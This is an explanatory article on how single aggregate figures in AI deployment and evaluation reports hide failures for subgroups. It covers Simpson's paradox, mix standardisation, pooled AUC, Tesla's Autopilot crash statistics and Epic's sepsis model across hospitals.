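# What coarse aggregation in AI deployment reporting hides

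## What a deployment report counts and how an average hides a failure

A deployment report describes how an artificial intelligence (AI) system performed in real use, rather than in tests before release. Social media platforms file such reports on automated moderation, hospitals write them on diagnostic models, and AI companies publish them on their chatbots. The readers are regulators, prospective customers, researchers, journalists and sometimes the people the system made decisions about. Most see only a few figures, such as one error rate for a whole platform or one accuracy figure for a hospital model.

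Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found no trusted standard for monitoring an AI system once it is in operation. Their study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one workshop participant said. So whoever writes a deployment report chooses what to count, and that choice determines which failures a reader can find.

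The reporting unit is what the author gives one figure for, such as a company, hospital, country, language or age group. Facebook's European reports, for example, give overturn rates (the share of automated decisions that the company later reverses) by language. A rate's denominator is what the count is divided by, such as users, messages, decisions or miles. An aggregate is a single figure computed over several groups together.

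### The basic rates

Suppose a filter screens 10,000 messages for scams, and people then check carefully and establish which ones were scams. The numbers here are invented.

| | Filter flagged it | Filter let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of the system's positive decisions that are right (30 of 50 flags, or 60%). Recall is the share of the cases it should catch that it does catch (30 of 100 scams, or 30%). The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags (20 of 9,900 legitimate messages, or 0.2%). Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right (9,910 of 10,000, or 99.1%).

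The filter therefore misses 70% of the scams and is still 99.1% accurate. A filter that flagged nothing would be 99.0% accurate. When bad cases are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how the system handles the good ones, so a company can publish a high accuracy figure for a product that misses most of the bad ones.

The denominator matters just as much for the 20 wrongly flagged messages, which are 0.2% of legitimate messages and 40% of flagged messages. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first will think much better of the filter than one who sees only the second.

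### The total as a weighted average

Any overall failure rate is a weighted average of the failure rates of the groups inside it:

R = Σ wₖ rₖ

Here R is the overall failure rate, rₖ is the failure rate in group k, and wₖ is that group's share of all cases. The shares add up to 1 and together make up the mix.

In another invented case, a system fails 2% of the time for 99% of its users and 30% of the time for the remaining 1%. The overall failure rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.28%, only 0.28 percentage points higher than if theiny group had the same 2% rate as everyone else. The average hides a fifteenfold difference in failure rates. If a million people each use the system once, the 10,000 people in the small group experience 3,000 of the 22,800 failures, or about 13%.

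A reader who has only the overall failure rate can still calculate an upper limit on any group's rate. A group can't have more failures than the total, so rₖ can be at most R / wₖ. With an overall rate of 2.28%, a group that makes up a tenth of users has a failure rate of at most 22.8%. For a group of 1%, the formula gives 228%, which sets no limit. The system could fail every member of that group and the company could still truthfully report 2.28%, provided the failure rate for everybody else was about 1.3%. As a rule of thumb, a low overall rate rules out total failure only for groups whose share of cases is larger than the rate itself.

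The formula also separates changes in the system from changes in who uses it. If the badly served group grows from 1% of users to 5%, the total rises from 2.28% to 3.40% even though the system hasn't changed. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, make the same point about tests. Their example is a commercial classifier that sorted faces into male and female with 90% accuracy. It would score far higher if it were retested only on light-skinned faces, without being any better at the task.

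Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses the weights. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, combines them into one overall score. Burnell and colleagues point out that a simple average of the tasks gives sports understanding the same weight as causal reasoning.

### Dilution, reversal and absence

A failure can drop out of sight through dilution, reversal or absence, and each calls for a different remedy.

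Dilution occurs when good results for a large majority hide a small group's failures in the average, as happened to the 1% above. In a real case, the face classifier was 90% accurate overall, but its error rate was 34.5% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, according to an earlier audit that Burnell and colleagues recount. Dilution can also make a system appear to improve while it gets worse for the small group. If the invented system's failure rate falls from 2% to 1.6% for the majority and doubles from 30% to 60% for the small group, the overall rate drops from 2.28% to about 2.18%, and the company reports an improvement.

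An average can also reverse a comparison between two systems. One system can do better than the other in every group and still do worse overall, a pattern statisticians call Simpson's paradox. This can happen when the better system handles more of the difficult cases. A diluted total still moves in the right direction when one group's results worsen and nothing else changes, but a reversed comparison can lead a buyer to pick the wrong product.

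A group is absent when nobody measured it, so its term is missing from the sum and its failure rate could be anything. Participants in the NIST workshops described staff who are never counted because they use AI services through personal accounts, where their employer cannot see what happens. In other cases the data includes the group but has no label for it, which researchers call hidden stratification. A bigger sample does not necessarily help. Burnell and colleagues note that collecting a large amount of data and splitting it at random, the usual way to build a test set, does not guarantee that the data covers the situations that matter.

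Anyone with the counts for each group can correct dilution and reversal with simple arithmetic, but correcting absence requires collecting new data or at least labeling existing data.

### What counts as one case

The cases so far have been either users or messages, and which one a report counts makes a large difference. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of its replies wrong, at random. Someone who sends 50 messages then has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or roughly 39%, chance of getting at least one wrong reply. A company could report that 1% of replies fail or that 39% of such users meet a failure. If all the errors fell on the same 1% of users, the rate per reply would still be 1%, but the rate per user would drop to 1%.

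In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much this matters for current models. They wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each built from one seed question. The researchers tested 18 models. On single tries, the five best were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and across the related prompts in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When a model got credit for succeeding at least once, all five solved every family.

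Those levels do not carry over to everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five calibration models got it wrong at least once in four tries. That rule favours questions on which models are inconsistent, so the gap is probably wider than it would be on a random sample of easy questions. The change of unit still applies to everyday use, because a customer who needs a task done correctly every day will learn little from the rate per attempt.

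The success rate per attempt also doesn't determine the success rate per task, because very different patterns of error can produce the same average. Two systems could each be right on half of all attempts, with a steady one always answering the same half of the questions correctly and an erratic one having an even chance on every attempt. If every question is asked twice, the steady system gets 50% of questions right at least once and 50% right both times, while the erratic one gets 75% and 25%. Someone who can check the answers and retry should therefore prefer the erratic system, while someone who can't should prefer the steady one.

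Real models with similar average scores can differ in how consistently they succeed. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put each test question to more than twenty models in several equivalent wordings. In 53% of the 118 pairs of models whose average success rates were within two points of each other, the better model depended on whether one success in five wordings was enough or all five had to succeed. Two versions of Meta's Llama model were within 0.1 points on average on a general knowledge test, but the older one was 10.0 points ahead when all five had to succeed and 9.3 points behind when one was enough.

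Newer models show the same thing on a smaller scale. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6-Sol on 25 solvable problems had overlapping margins of error. Over three runs, Astra solved every problem all three times, but Sol did so for only 16 of them.

### The case for a single figure

The aggregate is still useful. It takes only a count of failures and a count of cases, while a breakdown requires someone to label every case by group. It also lets a reader compare two systems, or two years, at a glance. Faghih and colleagues found that plain accuracy put models in much the same order as their stricter measure did (a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.93, where 1 means identical order). But among pairs of models within three points of each other on accuracy, the more accurate model was the less reliable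 one 24% of the time.

An aggregate is also stable. Over a million users, chance alone moves a failure rate of 2.28% by about 0.03 points in either direction. Rates for small groups vary far more. Suppose a company splits its users into 40 groups of 100, and the true failure rate is 2% in every one. On average, two of the groups will show a rate of 5% or more by chance, and a journalist could write an alarming and false story about either. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this danger and advise using large and varied samples, correcting for the number of comparisons, and naming the important groups in advance where possible.

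Readers' limited time and users' privacy are also reasons to aggregate. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who build or use AI evaluations. All the policy specialists among them said that policy readers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical detail. Finer breakdowns can also expose individuals, and Rao and colleagues list this conflict between detail and privacy among the barriers to monitoring.

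These are good reasons to publish a total, but weaker reasons to leave out the breakdown, because a company can print it beneath the total and mark which differences are too small to trust.

### The 2023 call for breakdowns

Burnell and colleagues made the best-known statement of that position in a *Science* article in April 2023. They asked evaluators to break down results by the features likely to affect performance and explain any averaging, to vary those features systematically in tests, to release every recorded result case by case, and to provide enough information about each test case for outsiders to run their own analysis. The case-by-case results matter most for outsiders, who can use them to group cases in ways the original evaluators never considered. An earlier analysis cited in the article found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

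In one of their examples, a system beat six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening. A breakdown of its errors showed that it had missed several cancers that all six had caught, and the researchers could not easily explain why. A hospital that knew only the overall score might have replaced its radiologists, even though the errors were a reason to use radiologists and software together.

Since then, tools for sharing case-level results have developed faster than the practice of sharing them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format and a public repository that now covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but the file for case-level results is optional. OpenEval, an archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), holds more than 10.7 million individual responses from 444 models. Yet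 the paper describes evaluators as routinely discarding case-level evidence once they have computed the average.

Reuel and colleagues audited about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had no other result to compare it with. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same pairing, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.

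Test questions are usually harmless, so evaluators could publish them. Deployment cases are harder to share because they are real people's messages, scans and job applications, and Rao and colleagues cite legal obstacles to sharing activity logs that contain personal data without consent. Outsiders can therefore rarely regroup the cases, and usually have only the reporting units that the company chose.

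## Checking whether the total contradicts its parts

When a deployment report compares two systems, or one system in two periods, and also gives figures by group, a reader can check whether the overall comparison agrees with the comparisons within each group. The reader needs to know how many cases each system handled in each group and how many it got right.

Suppose a company replaces version 1 of a customer service chatbot with version 2 and reports the share of chats each version resolved. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

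| | Version 1 resolved | Version 2 resolved |
|---|---|---|
| English chats | 450 of 500 (90%) | 792 of 900 (88%) |
| Tamil chats | 300 of 500 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| All chats | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 842 of 1,000 (84.2%) |

The company can truthfully announce that its resolution rate rose by 9.2 points, although version 2 did worse in both languages. The total rose because 90% of version 2's chats were in English, which both versions handle better.

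### The inequalities

Write a₁/n₁ for the share of group 1 that version 1 resolved and b₁/m₁ for the share that version 2 resolved, and do the same for group 2. Simpson's paradox occurs when

a₁/n₁ > b₁/m₁ and a₂/n₂ > b₂/m₂, but (a₁ + a₂)/(n₁ + n₂) < (b₁ + b₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

or when all three signs point the other way. In the example, 450/500 > 792/900 and 300/500 > 50/100, but 750/1,000 < 842/1,000. Charpentier (2025), in *When Numbers Mislead Us*, attributes the surprise to our intuition about averages: people expect an overall rate to be the plain average of the group rates. For version 1 that happens to work, because the two groups are the same size. For version 2 the plain average is 69%, about 15 points below the real total.

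People often use "Simpson's paradox" for any case in which a breakdown changes the conclusion. When two options are compared in two groups and in the total, each of the three comparisons can come out higher, lower or equal, which makes 27 combinations. In *Simpson's Paradox*, Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) count only four of these as the paradox: both groups clearly favour the same option, and the total favours the other option or neither. If the groups disagree, the total can't agree with both, so a mismatch isn't paradoxical. They also show that a reversal can appear and vanish repeatedly as data accumulate, so a company that updates cumulative figures every quarter should repeat the check every quarter.

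A reader without the full counts can sometimes rule out a reversal. If both systems handled the same mix of cases, a system that does better in every group also does better overall. An overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest group rates, so if one system's worst group rate is better than the other's best, no mix of cases can reverse the comparison.

### Berkeley's admissions of 1973

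In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, which looked like discrimination. When the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues compared men and women within each department, most of the women's apparent disadvantage disappeared.

Charpentier reprints the counts for six departments. Together they admitted 44.5% of men and 30.4% of women, yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six. About 51% of the men but only 7% of the women had applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants. Men had the higher rate in the other two departments, so this famous example is not a full reversal in Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay's sense.

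*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) corrects for the difference by giving both sexes the same mix of departments. With Charpentier's counts, this gives admission rates of 43.0% for women and 38.7% for men. But almost all of the women's lead comes from department A, where only 108 women applied and 89 were admitted. Without department A, the rates are 32.8% for women and 32.7% for men. A corrected total can depend heavily on one small cell of the table, so reports should include the counts with it.

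### Splitting a change into rates and mix

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that divides the difference between two overall rates into a part due to the group rates and a part due to the mix:

R₂ − R₁ = Σ ½(w₁ₖ + w₂ₖ)(r₂ₖ − r₁ₖ) + Σ ½(r₁ₖ + r₂ₖ)(w₂ₖ − w₁ₖ)

Here r₁ₖ and r₂ₖ are group k's rates under versions 1 and 2, and w₁ₖ and w₂ₖ are its shares of the chats. The left-hand sum multiplies each group's change in rate by its average share, and the right-hand sum multiplies its change in share by its average rate.

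For the chatbot, English chats have an average share of 0.7 and Tamil chats 0.3. The change in rates contributes 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−10) = −4.4 points. The average rates are 89% and 55%, so the change in mix contributes 89 × 0.4 − 55 × 0.4 = +13.6 points. The reported improvement of 9.2 points combines a 4.4-point loss in performance and a 13.6-point gain from the shift towards English.

With only two groups, the mix part is the average gap between them (34 points) times the shift in share (0.4). The wider the gap, the more a given shift in share changes the total. Version 2 would have matched version 1's 75% if the Tamil share had fallen from 50% to about 34%, and with any larger fall, the total would have shown an improvement.

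A standardised rate is easier to explain to readers than Kitagawa's formula. It applies one fixed mix to both versions:

| Mix applied to both versions | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% English, 50% Tamil | 75% | 69% | −6.0 |
| 90% English, 10% Tamil | 87% | 84.2% | −2.8 |

Kitagawa's −4.4 is the average of these two changes. Version 2 loses under either mix because it got worse in both languages. The size of the loss depends on the mix, so a report should state which mix it uses and keep it the same from year to year. Demographers have long needed rates calculated with a shared mix to compare young countries with old ones. Charpentier reports that in 1986 Sweden had 9.29 deaths per thousand people and Costa Rica had 8.12, although Sweden had the lower death rate at every age. Costa Rica's population was younger, with half its people under 20. The full reversal disappears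 when both countries' rates are calculated with the same age structure.

This arithmetic doesn't explain why the mix of languages changed. The company may have started selling in Britain, or Tamil speakers may have stopped using the chatbot because it failed them. If they did, the 13.6 points are partly a result of its failures. In the worst case, all 400 missing Tamil chats came from people who gave up. Counting those chats as unresolved would make version 2's overall rate 842 of 1,400, or 60%, and its Tamil rate 10%. Even the 50% Tamil rate could be too high, since people with difficult questions may have left first. If a report prints the number of chats in each language beside the rates, readers can at least see that Tamil chats fell from 500 to 100.

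### When to trust the parts and when the total

The same numbers can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on what the rows represent. If the rows of the chatbot table were "short chats" and "long chats" instead of "English" and "Tamil", version 2 would resolve a smaller share of each but a larger share overall. This could happen if version 2 gets to the point faster, so that many moderately difficult problems that used to take a long chat now take a short one. That shift lowers the success rate for short chats, and also for long chats, where only the hardest problems remain. In this case the total is right, and the breakdown would lead the company to withdraw a better product.

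The two stories differ in what causes what, which the table cannot show. A customer speaks Tamil before the chatbot does anything, but the chatbot partly determines how long the chat lasts. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that only causal knowledge of this kind can settle whether to trust the parts or the total. A working rule follows from his account: split the data by factors that precede the system's action, not by factors the action causes. This usually permits splitting by language, type of request or severity of illness on arrival. It usually rules out splitting by chat length, whether a case went to a human, or anything users did in response to an answer.

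Statisticians call a variable a collider if both the system and the outcome influence it. Restricting the data to one value of a collider can create a difference where none exists. For example, version 2 might ask for a rating more often, and annoyed customers might be more likely to leave one, so comparing only rated chats mixes the chatbot's quality with customers' rating habits.

Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay object to part of Pearl's account, arguing that the same data in the same context can sometimes support both readings, depending on the question. The original chatbot table fits their point. A Tamil-speaking customer needs the Tamil row. An engineer choosing between versions needs the rows or a standardised rate, because the total is a poor guide to which version is better. A manager planning next month's staffing needs the total, because human agents handle the unresolved chats, which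 fell from 250 to 158.

A reader can also make the opposite mistake and infer something about individuals from figures for groups. Charpentier describes a 1950 study in which the sociologist William Robinson found that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less literate on average than other residents. Similarly, a deployment report might show more chatbot failures in regions with more elderly residents, but that wouldn't show that elderly people experience the failures. The company would have to count failures by users' age to find out.

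### Uneven mix or different effects

Teng and Lin (2026), in *De-paradox Tree*, distinguish two situations that are both called Simpson's paradox. In one, the comparison has the same result in every group, but an uneven mix of groups distorts the total. Their example is a US government job-training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall. Participants earned more than non-participants both among Black people and among everyone else, so this is another full reversal. It arose because Black people had lower incomes to begin with and joined the programme more often, which lowered the participants' average.

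In the other situation, the treatment does affect people differently. Teng and Lin imagine that, within one of these groups, the training helps older workers and does nothing for younger ones. The results for some subgroups then match the total and others contradict it, even if the programme recruits from all of them equally.

Standardising corrects only for differences in mix. If one version is better in every group, it is better at any mix, and standardised rates will rank it higher. If it is better in some groups and worse in others, the ranking depends on the weights. For example, a version 3 of the chatbot might resolve 94% of English chats and 50% of Tamil ones. Compared with version 1, it would be 3 points worse at the even mix (72% against 75%) and 2.6 points better when 90% of chats are in English (89.6% against 87%). Its overall rate would be higher whenever Tamil chats made up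 less than about 29% of the total. No neutral mix can settle which version is better, and the company could reasonably use version 3 for English and version 1 for Tamil.

Teng and Lin's software looks for both problems. It divides the data into branches so that the people who received a treatment resemble those who did not, then divides the branches again where the best choice differs from person to person. In a test with two subgroups they had planted, the software found both, while the baseline method found neither. An analyst must supply suitable variables. Teng and Lin assume that none of these variables is a collider, and warn that splitting on a collider can invalidate the result.

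### Tesla's miles per crash

The clearest reversals above come from demography and social policy. In the following cases, which concern automated systems, breaking down the total shrinks a gap or reveals groups with conflicting results.

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the average distance its cars travelled between crashes. It gave one figure for driving with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and another for driving without Autopilot but with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Between July 2018 and March 2021, cars on Autopilot travelled 1.46 to 2.35 times as far between crashes as cars with only the active safety features, depending on the quarter. On average, their crash rate was 43% lower.

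However, drivers mostly use Autopilot on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of the difference this explains. Goodall used a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, in which 93% of miles with Autopilot and 30% of miles without it were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour. The difference in crash risk between freeways and other roads came from a larger study of about 3,500 people driving their own cars. They had 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off the freeway as on it, and did 28% of their driving on freeways.

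Tesla's figures for early 2021 implied 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without. If 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways and other roads were 2.01 times as dangerous, the Autopilot rate must have been about 22 on freeways and 45 elsewhere. Over the ordinary mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads, the Autopilot rate would be 38.6. The same steps raise the rate without Autopilot only slightly, to 49.5. Adjusting for road type therefore reduces Autopilot's advantage that quarter from 51% to 22%.

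Over all 11 quarters, the adjustment cut Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%. In two quarters, both in 2019, the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without. So the adjustment mainly shrinks the gap. Goodall could not have established a full reversal, because Tesla did not publish crashes by road type. The calculation assumes that the ratio of 2.01 holds with and without Autopilot, so the results for both road types must agree with the adjusted total.

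The result also depends on which crashes count. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. Goodall judged that severe and police-reportable crashes together came closest to that definition, and used them to calculate the 2.01. For airbag crashes alone, the same driving study found a slightly higher rate on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) than elsewhere (26). With that ratio, the adjustment would hardly change Autopilot's advantage. The airbag rates are based on only about nine crashes, too few to be conclusive, but they show that the 10% is uncertain enough to be better evidence that Tesla's published comparison was unfair than a measure of Autopilot's safety.

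Driver age matters mainly when comparing Teslas with other cars, because it affects crash rates with and without Autopilot alike. Tesla owners are mostly middle-aged or older, and under 1% are younger than 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers in the United States. Goodall calculated that Tesla's crash rates would be about 11% higher if its drivers had the same age mix as the general driving population.

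Tesla also changed its crash categories in 2021, and in January 2022 it revised its past reports to fit the new ones, according to Goodall's *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023). A reader comparing quarters needs to know which version of the report each figure comes from. The remedy for the road-type problem is to publish crash counts and miles separately for each type of road, with a matching human baseline. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, have produced such baselines for several urban areas, with separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets.

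### Recommender systems and their most popular items

Companies often test a new recommender system on records of what people clicked or rated under the old one. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021) argue in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* that these tests favour new systems that resemble the old one, because people can only click or rate items they see, and the old system showed a few items to almost everyone.

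They split the test data into heavily exposed items and all the rest, then compared pairs of models. The score is nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for placing the items a user liked near the top of the list. On MovieLens, a collection of a million film ratings, two standard models called BPR and WMF came out like this:

| Test data | Share of ratings | BPR | WMF |
|---|---|---|---|
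| 4 most exposed films | 1% | 0.695 | 0.418 |
| 3,445 other films | 99% | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| All films, standard score | 100% | 0.373 | 0.369 |

WMF did better on 99% of the ratings but lost overall because of four films. Jadidinejad and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox. Strictly, that term applies only when the result in every group is the reverse of the overall result, and here WMF did worse on the four films.

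Both models were tested on the same ratings, so the mix was identical. An average weighted by ratings would have been about 0.343 for BPR and 0.351 for WMF. The standard score puts BPR ahead instead because nDCG gives most credit for the top of each list, so a handful of popular films count for far more than 1%.

Data from Yahoo's music service can test whether the total or the larger group was right, because 5,400 of its users also rated songs chosen at random, free of the old system's influence. BPR had a higher standard score than a model called MF, 0.270 to 0.266. But MF scored higher on the 92% of ratings that did not involve the five most exposed songs, and also on the random songs, where it led by 0.172 to 0.169. These margins are small, but a wider comparison of 104 models is consistent with them. The standard ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the ranking on random songs, compared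 with 0.71 for a ranking that weighted the two groups by their share of ratings.

When the researchers scored only the top 10 or top 20 songs in each list, the reweighted ranking was no better than the standard one. In a smaller experiment with ratings of coats, reweighting raised the correlation only from 0.20 to 0.28, while discarding the most exposed items raised it to 0.51. A company that can show random items to a few users will learn more from that than from any reweighting.

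### Measures that do not average

Kitagawa's split and the standardised rate work only when the total is a weighted average of the group figures. Statisticians call such a measure collapsible. Accuracy is collapsible, with each group weighted by its share of all cases. Recall is weighted by each group's share of the cases that should be caught, the false positive rate by its share of the negative cases, and precision by its share of the system's flags. Because precision's weights depend partly on what the system flags, a new version can change the weights as well as the group rates.

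The AUC, the standard figure for medical risk models, is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. When a report pools two hospitals, many of these pairs consist of a sick patient from one and a healthy patient from the other. Neither hospital's own AUC includes those pairs, so the pooled AUC is not simply an average of the two.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients at hospital A have pneumonia and 10 of 1,000 at hospital B. A model gives every patient at A the same high score and every patient at B the same low score. Within each hospital all patients tie, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The pooled AUC compares every patient who has pneumonia with every patient who doesn't, across both hospitals. In 57% of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia is at A and the other is at B, so the model ranks them correctly. In about 1%, the hospitals are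 reversed and the model ranks the pair incorrectly. The remaining 42% are ties, which count as half right. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.78, although the model can't distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it at either hospital.

This can happen with real data. In a 2018 study of pneumonia detection in chest X-rays, John Zech and colleagues found that pneumonia was so much more common at one hospital system than at another that sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of about 0.86. A model that learns to recognise the hospital, perhaps from a marking on the film, can get much of that score without learning to detect signs of the disease.

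A simple defence is to calculate the AUC at each site and average the results. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) does this because pooling patients could reward a model for telling apart cohorts with different response rates. It also reports the AUC for each cohort, so readers can see whether any falls well below the average.

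But pairs from different groups sometimes matter. Doctors usually apply one risk threshold to everyone, so a model that ranks patients well within each group but scores one group too low will lead them to deny treatment to people who need it. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to calculate the AUC when there are several groups. A within-group AUC uses only pairs from the same group. A cross-group AUC takes the positive case from one named group and the negative case from another, which produces nine figures for three groups. The group-level AUC, which the paper proposes, uses every pair with at least one member from the group and gives one figure per group.

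They tested these measures on PREVENT, an equation that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using American health records with about 166,000 people in the test set. Among patients with public insurance, the within-group AUC was 0.676 and the group-level AUC was 0.825. The model was mediocre at ranking these patients against each other and much better when the comparison included everyone else.

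The researchers also calculated the concordance index, a measure related to the AUC that accounts for when each person fell ill. For the same patients, it fell from 0.683 within the group to 0.630 at group level, whereas the AUC rose. The two measures also disagreed about whether Hispanic patients fared better or worse than others at group level, although the within-group figures were close on both measures. A single group-level figure is therefore risky to publish as a verdict on who is well served. It also has the same problem as in the two-hospital example, because its cross-group pairs can raise a model's score for picking up which group is at higher risk on average. For a question about one site or group, the within-group figure is safer. For a question about a shared threshold, a report should add each group's recall and false positive rate at that threshold, which show whom the model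 misses.

### When the best model on average does worse for most patients

A related problem arises when a hospital chooses among many models instead of comparing two. Researchers have often found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on new data, which would make it fairly safe to buy whichever model did best elsewhere. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this pattern holds within subsets of the new data.

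For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of images and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 new images, accuracy on the old data correlated with accuracy on the new data as usual, at 0.86. They then used a search method, OODSelect, to find a large set of new images with the lowest possible correlation. The resulting set had 55,000 images, about 77% of the total, and a correlation of −0.60. Models that were more accurate on the old data tended to do worse on those images, but the remaining images outweighed them in the total.

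In a collection of photographs and drawings of everyday objects, the largest set with a clearly negative correlation covered 6% of the new data. The largest such set covered 25% for tumour slides at one hospital, 40% at another, and about half for toxic online comments. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, who drew on these results to say that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of new data. The researchers' paper supports a weaker claim, because a negative correlation means that models that were better on average tended to do worse on those cases, not that the top model came last.

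Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation on others, to guard against finding a bad subset simply because they had searched thousands of images. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The pattern did not hold for general-purpose vision-language models used without further training. Their accuracy on the selected images rose with their accuracy on the old data, though they may have been trained on some of the images.

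The selected X-rays would be hard to report as a separate row because no single label identifies them. Patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were only modestly more common among them (68% against 61% overall). Still, the two correlations imply that a hospital ranking these models by overall accuracy, even on the new X-rays, would tend to favour models that did worse on about three-quarters of those X-rays.

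## Reporting by hospital, employer or other institution

A hospital that buys a prediction model usually has only the vendor's performance figure, measured at other hospitals. That figure will hold at the new hospital only if its patients, routines, alert threshold and record-keeping are much like those at the hospitals where the vendor measured it. Employers who buy software to screen job applicants are in the same position. Separate figures for each customer show how much results differ. The best-documented example is a model that predicts sepsis.

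### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often recognise sepsis late. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of hospital record systems, released a model that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives Epic's own figure for the model's AUC as 0.76 to 0.83, from three sites.

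In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported that the model had an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, for a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Doctors had been slow to give antibiotics in only 183 of the cases it caught.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap to the two teams' different definitions of sepsis. Epic had counted every case billed as sepsis, although hospitals bill differently, and had dated its onset from the moment a doctor intervened. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but thought the company's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

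Local routines also affect the results, because the model can pick up on what doctors have already ordered. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, cite a test in which the first model had an AUC of 0.62 on all scores given before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Without the scores given after the first sign of treatment planning, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Much of the model's information apparently came from the actions of the doctors it was meant to alert. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore get different results if one orders blood tests sooner.

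### Nine hospitals in one network

The Michigan study covered one hospital, which might have been unusual. In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues published results for nine hospitals in a single network, from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained the separate figures by writing to the researchers:

| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
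| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The model was barely better than guessing at hospitals A and B, which had 41% of the encounters and, by the table's percentages, about 59% of the sepsis cases. Most patients with sepsis were therefore at hospitals where the model hardly worked. The plain average of the nine values hides this because, at 0.65, it suggests a mediocre but usable model.

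The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very sick. Hospital H had a moderate sepsis rate but a low AUC, so a buyer could not have predicted its result from the sepsis rate alone.

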